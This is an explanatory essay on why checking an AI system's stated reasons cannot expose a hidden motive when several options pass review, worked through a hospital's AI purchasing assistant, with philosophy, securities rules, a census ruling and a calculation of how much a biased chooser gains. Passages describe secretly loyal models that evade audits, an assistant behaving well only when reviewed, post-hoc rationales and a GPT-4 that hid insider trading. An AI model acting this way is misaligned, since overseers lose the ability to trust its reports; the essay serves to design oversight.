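# Hidden motives behind AI choices that can each be justified

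## What a checked justification shows and what it leaves open

People often oversee an AI system by having it give reasons for its recommendations, which a reviewer checks before anyone acts. This works well against mistakes and bluffs. It works less well when several recommendations would have passed, because sound reasons for one show that it is good enough but not why the system chose it. A system that leans towards some undisclosed end could therefore serve that end through choices that each pass review. Philosophers have long discussed the difference between the reasons for an act and a person's motive for doing it, and economists have modelled it. In AI safety, this gap is closely related to the informed oversight problem, the question of what an overseer needs to know about how a system arrived at an output in order to judge that output.

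Suppose a hospital uses an AI purchasing assistant to buy infusion pumps. A written standard requires a price below a set ceiling, a safety certificate, delivery by a set date and a minimum service contract. Eight bids meet the standard. The assistant recommends the fifth bid, saying that the pumps cost little to run and that the supplier repairs faults within two days. A purchasing officer checks both claims against the bid, finds them true, confirms that the bid meets the standard, and signs.

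The officer is the *overseer*, meaning the person, committee or program that decides whether an AI output is used. The eight bids are the *acceptable set*, meaning all the options that would meet the overseer's standard in this case. A *justification* consists of reasons that hold up when checked and show that an option is in the acceptable set. The *selection process* is whatever led the assistant to choose the fifth bid over the others: its instructions, the candidates it considered, any scores it gave them, the computation inside the model, and the training that shaped all of these. A *hidden motive* is an undisclosed consideration that systematically influences the choice. It doesn't have to be conscious or intentional, so a bias left over from training counts.

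Some writers use "justification" more broadly. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) uses it for everything that makes the use of a model defensible, including grounds to believe that the model reached its decision on legitimate considerations. In that sense, the officer has not finished justifying the purchase. The choice of word matters little, but the narrow sense separates two things that the officer has to find out by different means.

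### The argument

1. The officer's check establishes that the chosen bid belongs to the acceptable set.
2. Seven other bids belong to it too, and the same check would have passed any of them, each with sound reasons of its own.
3. The check would therefore have come out the same whichever bid the assistant had picked, so its result cannot explain why the assistant picked this one.
4. The eight bids differ in ways that the standard ignores, and some of those differences may matter to an undisclosed aim.
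5. An assistant with such an aim can pick, every time, the acceptable bid that serves the aim best, and then give the sound reasons that exist for that bid.
6. That assistant passes every check.

The argument shows only that an assistant with a hidden motive *can* pass. It doesn't make it likely that a given assistant has one, but the officer's file would look the same either way. The argument also assumes that the assistant can tell which bids will pass and which of those serve its aim. That seems a modest assumption when the standard is written and pass-or-fail. The claim that the bids differ in ways that matter is more fragile. The *room for choice* is how much the acceptable options differ in ways the standard ignores. Among eight nearly identical bids, an assistant with a hidden aim would have almost nothing to gain.

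Ridout (2020), in *A Model of Justification*, wrote down very nearly this chooser, with people in mind. Her decision maker has a true preference, written ≿, and also a set 𝓜 of rankings that, in his view, a good and reasonable person might hold. Faced with a menu of options A, he proceeds in two steps:

- M(A) = every option in A that at least one ranking in 𝓜 puts first
- c(A) = the option in M(A) that ≿ puts first

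The decision-maker in Ridout's model picks his favourite among the options he can defend. The hospital's standard is looser because it admits any bid that clears the thresholds, including bids that no sensible buyer would rank first. An assistant with a hidden preference would therefore usually have more options to choose from than M(A), the set the model allows.

Ridout built the model to account for a run of experiments. The oldest, by Snyder and colleagues in 1979, shows how ordinary the behaviour is. People chose between two rooms with film projectors, one empty and one with a person in a wheelchair sitting in it. They typically chose the empty room when the rooms showed different films, but not when both showed the same film. A taste in films is a respectable reason to prefer a room, and no single visitor who gave it could be faulted. Only a comparison of the two set-ups reveals the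 avoidance.

### Why this bid rather than that one

A reason why the fifth bid is acceptable may not explain why it was chosen over the second. In *Making a Difference*, the philosopher of science Lipton discusses an example that David Lewis gave about himself. In 1979 Lewis went to Monash University rather than to Oxford. He went to Monash partly because he wanted to be where he had good friends, but he had good friends in Oxford too, so that wish does not explain why he preferred Monash. An invitation from Monash does explain it, provided that Oxford sent none. Lipton proposes that an explanation of why one thing happened rather than another must cite a cause of the first that has no counterpart in the case of the second. He lists several cases that the proposal does not yet settle, but it is safe enough to conclude that shared causes do not explain such a preference. Every bid meets the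 price ceiling and the delivery date and includes the certificate and the service contract, so these features cannot explain why the fifth was chosen over the second.

The assistant might reply that its reasons apply only to the bid it chose. Suppose that only the fifth supplier promises repairs within two days. That is a real reason to favour the fifth bid. But the second bid may have the longest warranty and the seventh the lowest price, and the standard does not rank repair time above either. This leaves open why the assistant based its choice on repair time.

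Ridout's review also describes a 2004 experiment by Norton and colleagues in which subjects chose between a man and a woman for a traditionally male job. In one version the man had more education and the woman had more experience; in the other, the experimenters swapped these. Subjects tended to choose the man in both. They denied that gender had played any part and cited whichever qualification he had more of. A reviewer checking a single decision would have found the stated reason true and relevant.

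Lipton connects "why this rather than that?" to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which looks for a cause by comparing a case where the effect occurs with a similar case where it does not. Ideally, he adds, one would compare a case with itself in circumstances where the effect does not occur, but nobody can do that with a famine or an illness, so a similar case has to be used instead. An overseer can get closer to this ideal with an AI system. A *paired test* runs the same case twice with one consideration changed, to see whether the choice changes. For example, the hospital can submit the same eight bids twice and change only a supplier's name. The overseer can also compare the choice with a *reference set* of acceptable alternatives from a source that lacks the suspected motive. Either method can serve as an *outside test*, which uses only the system's inputs and outputs. *Inside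 access* means access to any other part of the selection process.

### Having a reason and acting for it

Philosophers describe the same gap in terms of reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* separates normative reasons, which favour an act, from motivating reasons, for which someone does it. Its example is a tax on sugary drinks. The tax may reduce child obesity, which is a good reason for it, but the government may introduce it wholly or partly because some of its members own shares in a company that sells low-sugar drinks. A hidden motive can therefore be decisive even when the good reason also motivated the decision.

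The standard modern source for the point is a 1963 essay by Donald Davidson, collected in *Essays on Actions and Events* (Davidson, 2001), which observes that someone may have a reason to do a thing and do it, but not for that reason. Davidson discusses a driver who comes up to a turn, knows that he ought to signal, knows how, and raises his arm. This shows that the driver had a reason to raise his arm, but not yet that he raised it for that reason. Davidson held that the reason for which someone acts is a cause of the act. *Reasons, actions, and the will* credits him with making this the dominant position, though it has rivals, and Hieronymi (2011), in *Reasons for Action*, offers a different account of how an agent's reasons explain what the agent does. The hospital does not have to wait until this debate is settled, because it wants to know whether its assistant's choice would have changed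 had some consideration been different, and that is a causal question on any theory of human action.

Kant gives an older example in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals*, a merchant who charges everyone the same fixed price, even a child. His customers are served honestly, but Kant denies that this is enough to conclude that he acts from a principle of honesty, because where trade is brisk his own advantage requires the same price. For now, the merchant's motive does his customers no harm, since he would charge the same price out of honesty or self-interest. The purchasing assistant's case is worse in this respect, because its hidden motive may already be changing which pumps the hospital buys.

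Software can meet the definition even if it has no motives in the human sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes reasons that explain an act without justifying it and without being what the agent took to favour it, and a statistical tendency to favour one supplier fits that description. Even in people, the influence need not involve a lie. In a 2016 study that Ridout also reviews, Gneezy and colleagues offered subjects bribes to name a particular joke as the funniest or to recommend a particular investment. The bribes worked only on subjects who saw them *before* they evaluated the options. Ridout infers that people took the bribe only if they could first convince themselves that the better-paid option was better.

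With language models, the stated reasons may also come after the choice. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes a game in which a user tells a model to secretly choose a number from 1 to 10 and reply only that it has done so. Some turns later, the user asks for the number. If the game is played many times with all randomness switched off until that last answer, the model's internal state is identical in every game up to the final question. If the answers still differ, the model cannot have fixed a particular number in advance. The paper extends the point to explanations: a model may produce a rationale after the choice has become part of the text it is continuing. An assistant that names the fifth bid and then writes its reasons is in that situation. Reasons that it writes before the pick are somewhat better evidence, though the order alone does not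 prove that they led to it.

Philosophers of science draw a related distinction between how someone found a claim and what justifies it, and they usually disregard the first when judging the claim. A theorem first guessed in a dream is still sound once someone has proved it. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, applies this distinction to AI credit scoring and argues that justification is the better standard, since a legal rationale is much more useful to a consumer than an account of a model's weights. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) similarly distinguishes an explanation, which describes how a decision came about, from a justification, which gives reasons that make it acceptable. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) holds that people who ask "why?" of an AI system want reasons, not full transparency. This seems right for the refused borrower. It is harder to apply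 to the hospital, because a proof settles whether a theorem is true, while the justification here shows only that eight bids are acceptable. How the assistant found its answer determines which of the eight the hospital pays for. Górski also notes that seemingly neutral data can bring race or gender into a credit score, and a sound rationale for a single refusal need not reveal that.

### Where a hidden motive can come from

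An operator or an attacker can plant a hidden motive in a model. Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, call a model secretly loyal when its outputs advance a specific actor's interests and nobody has disclosed this to operators, auditors or users. They report that researchers can already train proof-of-concept loyalties into openly available models that evade black-box auditing, which works from outputs alone. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* also requires that someone caused the loyalty on purpose. It summarises two scales on which such loyalties vary, the range of situations that activate them and how much the model decides for itself how to act on them. A purchasing assistant that picks one named company whenever that company's bid is acceptable would be low on both scales. An assistant that works out for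 each tender which acceptable bid would most help the actor it serves would be high on both, and its loyalty would be much harder to notice.

Training can also give an assistant a motive that nobody intended. If the people who rated its practice recommendations felt more comfortable with well-known brands, the assistant may have learned to favour large suppliers, and the suppliers who profit may never know about it.

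The system may also pursue a goal of its own that no one gave it. For example, an assistant might prefer whichever pumps gave it wider access to the hospital's network because that access served some further end. This is the hardest possibility to establish, and Shkolnikov gives good grounds for caution about it. In a well-known experiment by Scheurer and colleagues, GPT-4 played an investment manager, traded on an insider tip and then hid this from its manager, but the experimenters' prompt had supplied the role and the objective around which the behaviour formed. It is often impossible to identify the source of a choice from behaviour alone. Kwon and colleagues mention a deployed frontier model that systematically consulted one individual's views before it answered some politically sensitive questions. Either an instruction or an unintended effect of training could produce that habit.

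There may also be no motive. Language models usually pick each next word partly at random, so the fifth bid may have won largely by chance. Shkolnikov imagines a machine that flips one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time it trades and denies it, which looks like deceit but is only chance. The definition of a hidden motive includes the word "systematically" to exclude such cases.

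A false justification is a different problem from a hidden motive. If the assistant claims repairs take two days but the bid lists five days, the officer can catch the error by reading the bid. More careful reading will catch more such errors, but it won't expose a hidden motive, which requires no false statement about the bids. The two problems are easy to confuse when the assistant says, "I chose the fifth bid because of its repair time." The assistant is claiming both that the fifth bid offers quick repairs and that quick repairs decided the choice. The bid documents can confirm the first claim but contain no evidence for or against the second.

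### Where the argument does not apply

If only one bid passes, any assistant that keeps to the standard must recommend it, so a hidden motive can't change the recommendation. The exception is when the assistant may also recommend buying nothing, because it then has two acceptable options.

The argument also fails where the standard ranks the options completely. Suppose the hospital's rule is to take the cheapest certified pump, with a fixed rule for ties. If the officer checks that the fifth bid comes first, no other bid could have passed that check. In Ridout's terms, 𝓜 contains a single ranking without ties, so M(A) contains one option and the true preference cannot affect the choice. The officer has to check the ranking itself, because all eight bids could pass a check that only confirms a bid is good.

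Both exceptions depend on who wrote the standard and who assembled the candidates. *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments* (2023) warns that anyone free to narrow the feasible options and frame the objective can make any decision look optimal, and that people sometimes fit the optimisation problem to a decision they have already made. If an assistant proposes the weights for price and repair time, or drafts a specification that only one supplier can meet, it has no choice among the bids but had a wide choice of standards. The six steps apply unchanged to that earlier choice. To rely on either exception, the hospital needs someone other than the assistant to fix the requirements and the ranking before the bids arrive, and must make sure that the assistant did not decide which bids came in.

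## Which oversight goals need more than a checked output

A purchasing officer who has checked the fifth bid knows the pumps are acceptable. Whether she needs to know more depends on what the hospital wants from her review. If it only wants working pumps at a fair price, she can sign. If it has also promised its suppliers an impartial tender, an undisclosed preference for one of them would break that promise even if the pumps are good, and her check would not reveal the preference.

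The table lists six goals an overseer might have and the evidence each would need, assuming the hospital could carry out every test well. An output check compares the recommended option with the standard and tests the stated reasons. A comparison or pattern puts the choice next to something else, such as the rejected bids, the same tender with one detail changed, or last year's purchases.

| Goal | Output check | Comparison or pattern | Inside access |
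|---|---|---|---|
| This output meets a complete standard | Enough | Not needed | Not needed |
| It is the best available for the person served | Needed, but not enough | Needed, and enough if the ranking and the field of options are complete | Not needed |
| No forbidden or conflicted consideration decided it | Not enough, unless only one option could pass | Can expose any consideration that the overseer thinks to vary | Needed to rule out the rest |
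| Many choices do not add up to undue influence | Not enough | Needed, and enough to find the influence | Useful for finding the cause |
| The system deserves trust where nobody checks | Weak evidence | Better evidence, if the unchecked cases resemble the tested ones | Needed, and may still fall short |
| Someone is accountable | Enough to answer for the result | Needed to answer for unequal treatment | Needed to answer for the choice, mostly as records |

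### What each goal needs

If the written standard contains everything the hospital cares about, any bid that meets it is good enough, even if the assistant picked it by lottery. But few standards are complete. The hospital's four requirements don't cover whether the pumps accept other manufacturers' tubing, and tubing might cost more over ten years than the pumps. The officer must also be able to check each requirement. She can read a price off a bid, but if the hospital had asked an AI system to write the pumps' control software, she might read every line and still miss a deliberate fault. In both situations the hospital needs a fuller standard or a better check, and knowing how the AI made its choices would help mainly by suggesting where to look.

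Suppose the hospital wants the best pumps for its patients, not just acceptable ones. There can be good reasons for the fifth bid even if the second is better, so the officer has to rank all eight by what patients need. If the fifth comes first, the assistant's motive is irrelevant to this goal. But if the assistant gathered the bids, it may have left out a better ninth, so she would also have to search the market herself. Ranking and searching are most of the work the hospital bought the assistant to do. Often there is also no single best bid, because nobody at the hospital has decided how many months of warranty a day's delay in repairs is worth. "The best available" then means only that no other bid is clearly better, and several bids may meet that standard.

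A rule against favouring a supplier in which the buyer has a stake concerns what caused the choice, so the officer needs a paired test, such as one that swaps the suppliers' names. Experimenters have tested for the effect of sponsorship on AI recommendations in this way, and courts do something similar when they compare the jurors a lawyer rejected with those the lawyer kept. A negative result is less informative than a positive one because it covers only what she thought to vary. The assistant might identify the favoured supplier by its delivery port or the layout of its documents. It might also favour any pump that needs a network connection, which swapping names would not reveal. Only a good enough view of the selection process could rule out influences that nobody thought to test. Even with such a view, an auditor who finds that the model has encoded a supplier's country still has to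 show that this affected the choice.

To detect undue influence, a hospital has to look at its purchases in total. If it runs 40 tenders in a year, each with several acceptable bids, and one company wins 31, every purchase may be in order, but the hospital now depends on that company for its pumps, beds and monitors. If the hospital objects to the dependence itself, the totals are all the evidence it needs. If it wants to know the cause, inside access would help distinguish a hidden motive from a sensible preference for compatible equipment. Influence may be harder to detect when it is spread across many hospitals. If 200 hospitals use the same assistant and it slightly favours the same company at each, every hospital's totals will look ordinary, and someone would have to pool their records to notice the pattern.

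The hospital may also want to let the assistant order small items, such as tubing and dressings, without any review. Its record in reviewed tenders supports this only if it behaves the same way when its orders aren't reviewed. An assistant with a hidden aim would do best to behave well in reviewed tenders and pursue the aim in unreviewed orders. Reviewing a random sample of orders afterwards would help a good deal with cheap, frequent purchases, where the hospital can absorb a few bad ones before it notices, but much less with a rare order that nobody can reverse. Audits of outputs alone have already failed to find loyalties that researchers planted in models, so for this goal the hospital needs inside access, and even that may not be enough if the auditors look in the wrong place.

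Accountability involves several demands. The officer can answer for the pumps if she has sound reasons for accepting them. But a losing bidder may ask why the hospital rejected its eighteen-month warranty in May after accepting the same warranty from a competitor in March. To answer, the officer has to compare the two decisions. The bidder may also ask whether anyone told the assistant to prefer the competitor. To answer that, she needs the assistant's instructions, the names of the people who changed them, the model version, and any payments from suppliers to the company that sells the assistant. These records count as inside access, but the hospital can keep them without understanding neural networks.

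### The case for justification alone

Some philosophers would object to most of the right-hand column. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) argue in *Justifiability and AI* that people affected by automated decisions have a right to a justification, and that explaining how an AI system works is neither necessary nor sufficient for using it ethically. They hold that only normative reasons, not motivating ones, matter in assessing an algorithm's decision.

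The immediate target of Babic and colleagues is a family of tools that are said to explain opaque models. LIME, one of the best known, takes a single decision, such as a refused loan, and fits a simple linear model that gives the same result. The applicant is then told that a higher income would have changed the outcome. But the linear model can match the opaque model on that decision without matching it on others, so the explanation one applicant gets may not hold for the next. They call this a rationalisation that people mistake for a cause, and would prefer to promise a moral justification and provide one.

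They also deny that trust requires understanding. People have trusted paracetamol for decades because of trials, regulators and doctors, although scientists still do not fully understand how it works. The paper also imagines a simple, fully transparent algorithm that allocates donor organs fairly, except that it lowers the chances of any patient who drives a red sports car. Anyone who understood it would trust it less, so transparency need not increase trust. But the patients would be right to lose trust, and they would have learned of the flaw only because they could see how the algorithm worked. An overseer who wants to exclude irrelevant considerations would count that as a success for inside access.

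The paper's main analogy is with courts. An appeals court reviews the reasons in a trial judge's opinion, not the judge's motives, even if it suspects that a former prosecutor is too favourable to the police. A decision can have several sound legal justifications, and people often do not know their own motives. The paper concedes in a footnote that evidence of a bribe would be relevant and calls this an extreme exception, but for a purchasing assistant it is the central case. A bribed judge can write a flawless opinion whenever the law permits either outcome, just as an assistant can give true reasons for any of the eight bids. Appeals courts can also ignore motive partly because other rules deal with it, such as the requirement that judges step aside from cases in which they have a financial interest. The hospital has no equivalent rule for its assistant unless it creates one.

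Defenders of justifiability have a stronger case on fairness. When people make decisions without software, an auditor can't read their thoughts, but can check whether their stated standards were reasonable and consistently applied. The same audit works for an AI system's justifications. Inspecting the system's internals can even mislead. An assistant might give weight to a supplier's country because deliveries from there tend to arrive on time, so an auditor who found that variable would not yet have found anything unfair. This argument seems right, and it is a good reason not to treat inside access as the remedy for every complaint about fairness. But checking for consistency requires comparing cases, so a single checked output is still not enough. The audit would also miss a hidden motive in an assistant that cited repair time when it bought pumps and warranty when it bought beds, since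 a hospital might reasonably care about different things in the two purchases.

They argue similarly that someone challenging a decision should care whether it met the proper standard, regardless of how the machine works. This is true for a supplier whose bid was better than the winner's, because it can complain about the result. But if a supplier's bid was only as acceptable as the winner's, and the assistant passed it over because of a payment from the winner, the supplier can challenge only how the choice was made.

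A further reply is that the officer makes the decision, and that it is honest whatever happened in the software, because she acts on reasons she has checked. But she would have accepted the second bid for equally good reasons, so the assistant decided between the two. Babic and colleagues themselves observe that justifications are typically not unique.

Finally, defenders of justifiability expect bad recommendations to come with bad reasons, since defending a mistake usually takes another mistake. Checking the reasons should therefore make the combined system more reliable, which gives the hospital a strong reason to keep checking for errors. But this argument doesn't cover a biased choice among acceptable bids, because such a choice may involve no error.

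The case for justification succeeds completely where the goal is to meet a complete standard. It also succeeds where the goal is to choose the best available option, as long as the reasons compare that option with its rivals. It covers the part of accountability that concerns the result, and a hospital can indeed discover undue influence without looking inside the model. It fails for conflicted considerations, and for trust where nobody checks, because a justification can't protect anyone if nobody reads it. Babic and colleagues may be closer to this position than their examples suggest. They allow a justification to rest on the process as well as the outcome, and they object when a clinic that treats the sickest patients first switches to the poorest, even if the final mix of patients looks fair.

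### Permissible acts with bad motives

In *Moral Dimensions* (2008), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon gives a more general reason to disregard motive. He argues that an agent's intention rarely decides whether an act is permissible. Permissibility depends on the considerations for and against the act, and someone deciding what to do should weigh those rather than her own motives. A doctor who gives the right drug only to impress a colleague still acts permissibly.

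By the same reasoning, the hospital may accept the fifth bid even if the assistant was biased, as long as the purchase breaks no promise or rule about how the hospital chooses. The bias doesn't make the pumps any worse, and the officer who later learns of it doesn't have to return them. Scanlon's claim therefore supports the output check where the goal is a complete standard.

It lends less support elsewhere, because Scanlon does not say that intentions are unimportant. He separates the permissibility of an act from its meaning, which depends on the agent's reasons and bears on blame. He accepts that an intention can be evidence of what the agent will do next, which is what the hospital wants to know before it stops reviewing the tubing orders. He also allows exceptions, such as when other people are entitled to expect an agent to act for certain reasons. Bidders are plausibly entitled to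 expect this when the hospital has advertised a tender as impartial. A hospital could therefore accept Scanlon's whole view and keep every row of the table. If software has no intentions that anyone could blame, the question is whether to blame the people who gave it the preference or failed to look for one.

### Suitable advice and best interest

American stockbrokers worked for years under a rule much like the hospital's standard. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulation Best Interest (Reg BI)* explains that brokers traditionally earned a commission on each transaction, and that their recommendations had to meet a suitability standard set by FINRA, which oversees brokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Suppose that four funds would pass a suitability check for a retired teacher, and that one of them pays the broker three times as much as the others. The broker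 could recommend that fund to every such customer and have true reasons on file each time.

The SEC's *Regulation Best Interest* (2019) tightened this. A broker who makes a recommendation to a retail customer must now act in the customer's best interest and may not put his own interest first. Disclosing a conflict is not enough to comply. The rule has four parts:

- *Disclosure:* the broker tells the customer the important facts about fees, services and conflicts of interest.
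- *Care:* the broker weighs risks, rewards and costs, and should consider reasonable alternatives that the firm offers.
- *Conflicts:* the firm has written policies to identify conflicts and to disclose or remove them, and it must reduce those that tempt individual brokers to put themselves or the firm first.
- *Compliance:* the firm has written policies for following the rule as a whole.

The duty of care adds a comparison to the old check, because the broker must now consider the other three funds. It also requires a broker who recommends a series of trades to have grounds to believe that together they are not excessive, even if each one would be in the customer's interest on its own. Before 2019 that test applied only to brokers who controlled the customer's account. The conflict policies also cover how brokers choose what to recommend. Firms must eliminate sales contests, quotas and bonuses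 tied to selling particular securities within a limited period, whether or not anyone can show that a contest changed a recommendation.

The SEC defines a conflict as an interest that might incline a broker, "consciously or unconsciously", to give advice that is not disinterested. A violation does not require proof that the broker meant to do wrong. Both rules suit software well because an overseer can act on an incentive without first proving a state of mind.

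The rule does not require brokers to recommend the best product. A majority of the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee wanted brokers to recommend what they reasonably believed to be the best of the options available to them. The SEC answered that brokers need not examine every alternative or identify one "best" product, and that cost should never be the only consideration. Brokers therefore have fewer acceptable products to choose from than before, but usually still several, which is a good reason for the conflict policies.

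Abolishing commissions would have removed the motive more thoroughly. The SEC kept them because a customer who buys a fund and holds it for years may pay less with a single commission than with an annual fee. It also pointed to a stricter Department of Labor rule, which a court later struck down. In a survey of 21 firms by the brokers' trade association, 53% had reduced or ended brokerage advice in response to that rule. The association had an interest in that finding, but such a loss of advice is plausible. A hospital that banned every AI assistant whose maker has dealings with medical suppliers might likewise find few left to buy.

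In July 2023 the SEC proposed a rule that sought to prevent brokers and investment advisers from using predictive analytics, including AI, to steer investors in ways that benefit the firm and harm the investor (the law firm Vedder Price, *SEC Withdraws Numerous Proposed Rules*, 2025). Firms would have had to evaluate the conflicts of interest involved (Swan and Appelman, *SEC Withdraws 14 Pending Rule Proposals*, 2025). The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, along with 13 others, before it took effect. The SEC's notice, *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025), does not assess the proposal's merits. The SEC does not intend to issue final rules on any of the 14 and would start again with a new proposal if it returned to the subject.

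The withdrawal of the 2023 proposal did not change Regulation Best Interest, so a broker who passes on a model's recommendation still owes the customer all four duties. The proposal would have covered a firm's dealings with investors in general, including those in which software can influence people without recommending anything.

### A contrived reason

Congress and the SEC can write down the duty of loyalty that brokers owe their customers. It is less clear what an official with wide discretion owes the public when the official's stated reason is good enough by itself. The best-known American case on this question is the Supreme Court's *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019).

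In March 2018 the Secretary of Commerce, Wilbur Ross, announced that the 2020 census would ask about citizenship. The only reason he gave was that the Department of Justice had requested the data to help enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. A majority of the Supreme Court held that his decision passed the ordinary test for agency decisions, which requires the agency to consider the evidence and give a satisfactory explanation. The decision would therefore have passed an output check, but a different majority of five sent it back because Ross's explanation did not match how he had made the decision.

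The majority started from rules that favoured Ross. A court normally looks only at the agency's stated explanation and its official record. It may not reject a stated reason just because the agency also had unstated ones, and politics may influence policy. A court may look further only on a strong showing of bad faith. But here the parties had agreed to add more than 12,000 pages of internal material to the record. This material showed that Ross started work on the question about a week after taking office, and it gave no sign that he had voting rights in mind. His policy director saw it as his job to "find the best rationale". He first tried to get a request from the Department of Homeland Security and from an immigration office, neither of which enforces the Voting Rights Act. The Justice Department's civil rights lawyers showed interest only after Ross contacted the Attorney General. Their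 letter drew heavily on material from Ross's department, and they later declined to discuss other ways of getting the data.

The majority said that no single step was improper, but that the evidence as a whole showed the only stated reason was contrived. Agencies must explain their decisions so that courts and the public can examine the real reasons, and accepting an invented one would defeat the purpose of review. The majority did not hold that the question itself was unlawful, so Ross could have tried again with a genuine reason.

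Justice Thomas, joined by Justices Gorsuch and Kavanaugh, objected that the Court had never before struck down an agency's action solely because it doubted the sincerity of an adequate rationale. He argued that pretext could matter, if at all, only where the record proved that the stated reason had played no part. He thought the evidence showed at most that Ross had several reasons. New department heads often arrive with a policy in mind and look for support. Five other Justice Department lawyers had reviewed the letter, and Ross had changed his original plan after hearing from the Census Bureau. Thomas also said that courts owe executive officials a presumption of good faith. He wrote that someone already inclined to distrust Ross could pin the same facts to a corkboard and connect them with string into a conspiracy. He expected opponents of every major policy to try this, causing extensive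 depositions and delay.

Commentators have also disagreed about the ruling. Murray (2020), in *Reconceptualizing Pretext's Role in Administrative Law*, argues that the Court was wrong and that the governing statute does not forbid pretextual explanations. SCOTUSblog, which reports on the Court, read the decision more narrowly, saying that the law has long tolerated some pretext and that the new requirement may be only that the pretext be plausible. *The Supreme Court Holds the Line on Truth over Pretext* (2019), in The Regulatory Review, recounts that officials at first announced that the census would go ahead without the question, although the political fight continued. The 2020 form did not include the question.

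The dispute tests the last row of the table. If accountability means only that someone can defend the result, Thomas is right and the inquiry should have ended with the output check. The majority wanted officials to answer for the choice they actually made, which it could not have judged without the internal documents. The majority's aim seems better for the hospital, since a losing bidder wants to know whether the tender was honest. But the majority's rule would catch few biased assistants, because it forbids an invented reason when that is the only one stated, but allows unstated reasons alongside a genuine one. An assistant that gave real weight to repair time but also favoured the fifth supplier would pass. Allowing this makes sense for governments, because voters can punish them for their political reasons at the next election. A hospital has no reason to allow it in purchasing software,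 so its rules should require disclosure of every consideration that regularly affects the choice.

Thomas's presumption of good faith does not apply to an assistant either, because it expresses respect for officials who have sworn an oath and belong to an equal branch of government. His warning about corkboards is still relevant, since an assistant's logs can easily run past 12,000 pages, and an auditor who searches them for favouritism will find passages that resemble it. Losing bidders will have a strong incentive to ask for such a search. The hospital would do better to decide, before anyone complains, which records an auditor will read and what would count as evidence of favouritism.

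## How much a hidden aim can gain from acceptable choices

Suppose the hospital's assistant did have a hidden aim. How far it could advance that aim while every purchase still passed review would depend heavily on how much the acceptable bids differ in their value to that aim, and less than one might expect on the number of bids.

Suppose all eight pump suppliers buy parts from the same company, and the assistant favours the bid that earns that company the most. The company's profit varies from bid to bid for reasons unrelated to pump quality. Let *s* be the standard deviation of that profit. If profits follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, about two-thirds of them lie within *s* of the average.

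Over many tenders, an assistant with no interest in the parts company would pick bids that earn the company the average profit. An assistant that favours the company picks the most profitable of the *N* acceptable bids for it every time. The gain is the difference between these two profits.

### Picking the best of several bids

1. Measure each bid's profit as a distance from the average, in units of *s*. Let Φ(x) be the chance that one bid falls below x, and φ(x) the height of the bell curve at x.
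2. If the bids vary independently, the chance that all *N* fall below x is Φ(x)^N.
3. The largest of them therefore has the probability density N φ(x) Φ(x)^(N−1).
4. Averaging x over that density gives the expected maximum, m(N) = N ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)^(N−1) dx.
5. The gain per decision is *s* × m(N).

Two bids lie 1.13*s* apart on average, and the better one is half that distance above their midpoint, so m(2) is about 0.56. Calculating m for larger sets usually requires a computer, and *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives the general integral and a few lines of code for it. Chen and Tyler (1999) approximate m(N) as Φ⁻¹(0.5264^(1/N)), which is within 1% of the exact value for both 8 and 100 bids.

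| Acceptable bids | Expected maximum m(N) | Gain over 1,000 decisions if *s* = $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | $0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | $0.56 million |
| 4 | 1.03 | $1.03 million |
| 8 | 1.42 | $1.42 million |
| 100 | 2.51 | $2.51 million |

Twenty-five hospitals that each run 40 tenders a year make a thousand decisions. If each tender has eight acceptable bids, the assistant steers about $1.42 million to the parts company over that year without failing any check. The total varies little by chance, with a standard deviation of about $19,000.

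The gain rises quickly with the first few acceptable bids and then slowly. A second bid adds 0.56*s*, while going from a hundred bids to a thousand adds only about 0.7*s*. Cutting the acceptable set from eight bids to two therefore removes only about 60% of the gain. Because the gain is proportional to *s*, a standard that reduced the spread in what the bids earn the parts company by 60% would do as much as removing those six bids.

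Even the 60% depends on who draws up the shortlist. If the assistant does, it can put forward the two bids that earn the company most. Even if the officer then chose between them by tossing a coin, the company would gain about $1,140 per tender, 80% of what it gained when the assistant chose alone. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) uses the distinction in economics between formal and real authority to make the general point that a system that proposes the options can acquire real authority even if managers keep the right to sign off.

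### What the calculation assumes

The assistant in this example knows exactly what each bid is worth to the parts company. If it has only an estimate, the gain is multiplied by the correlation between the estimate and the true value, so a correlation of 0.5 halves it. The bids' values also vary independently in this example. If they are correlated, perhaps because all eight suppliers use the same motor, the assistant can gain only from the differences that remain. With a correlation of r between any two bids' values, the gain is *s* × √(1−r) × m(N), so a correlation of 0.75 halves it.

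The assumption that profits follow a bell curve matters less for small sets of bids than for large ones. If profits were spread evenly between a lowest and a highest value, with the same standard deviation, the best of eight bids would be worth 1.35*s* rather than 1.42*s*. The best of a hundred would be worth only 1.70*s* rather than 2.51*s*, because an even spread has no rare, very profitable bids. So the figure for eight bids is fairly robust, but anyone applying the formula to the thousands of texts or programs an AI system could produce for one request should first check how the extreme values are distributed.

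If the eight pumps really are equally good, the hospital loses nothing, and the $1.42 million comes out of what the suppliers would have paid other parts makers.

### When the hidden aim overlaps with quality

Acceptable bids usually differ in quality. Suppose their value to the hospital also has a standard deviation of $1,000, and let ρ be the correlation between a bid's quality and its profit for the parts company. An honest assistant that always chose the best pumps would still earn the company ρ × *s* × m(N) more than the average bid would. The hidden motive adds only the remaining (1−ρ) × *s* × m(N), and the hospital loses the same amount in quality compared with the best bid.

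With eight bids and no correlation, the hospital loses about $1,420 per tender. With a correlation of 0.5 it loses about $710, and with perfect correlation it loses nothing, since the company's favourite bid is always the best one. If the correlation is −0.5, perhaps because the company earns most from pumps that wear out early, the loss rises to about $2,140. These pumps still pass, but on average they are worse than the hospital would get by picking an acceptable bid at random.

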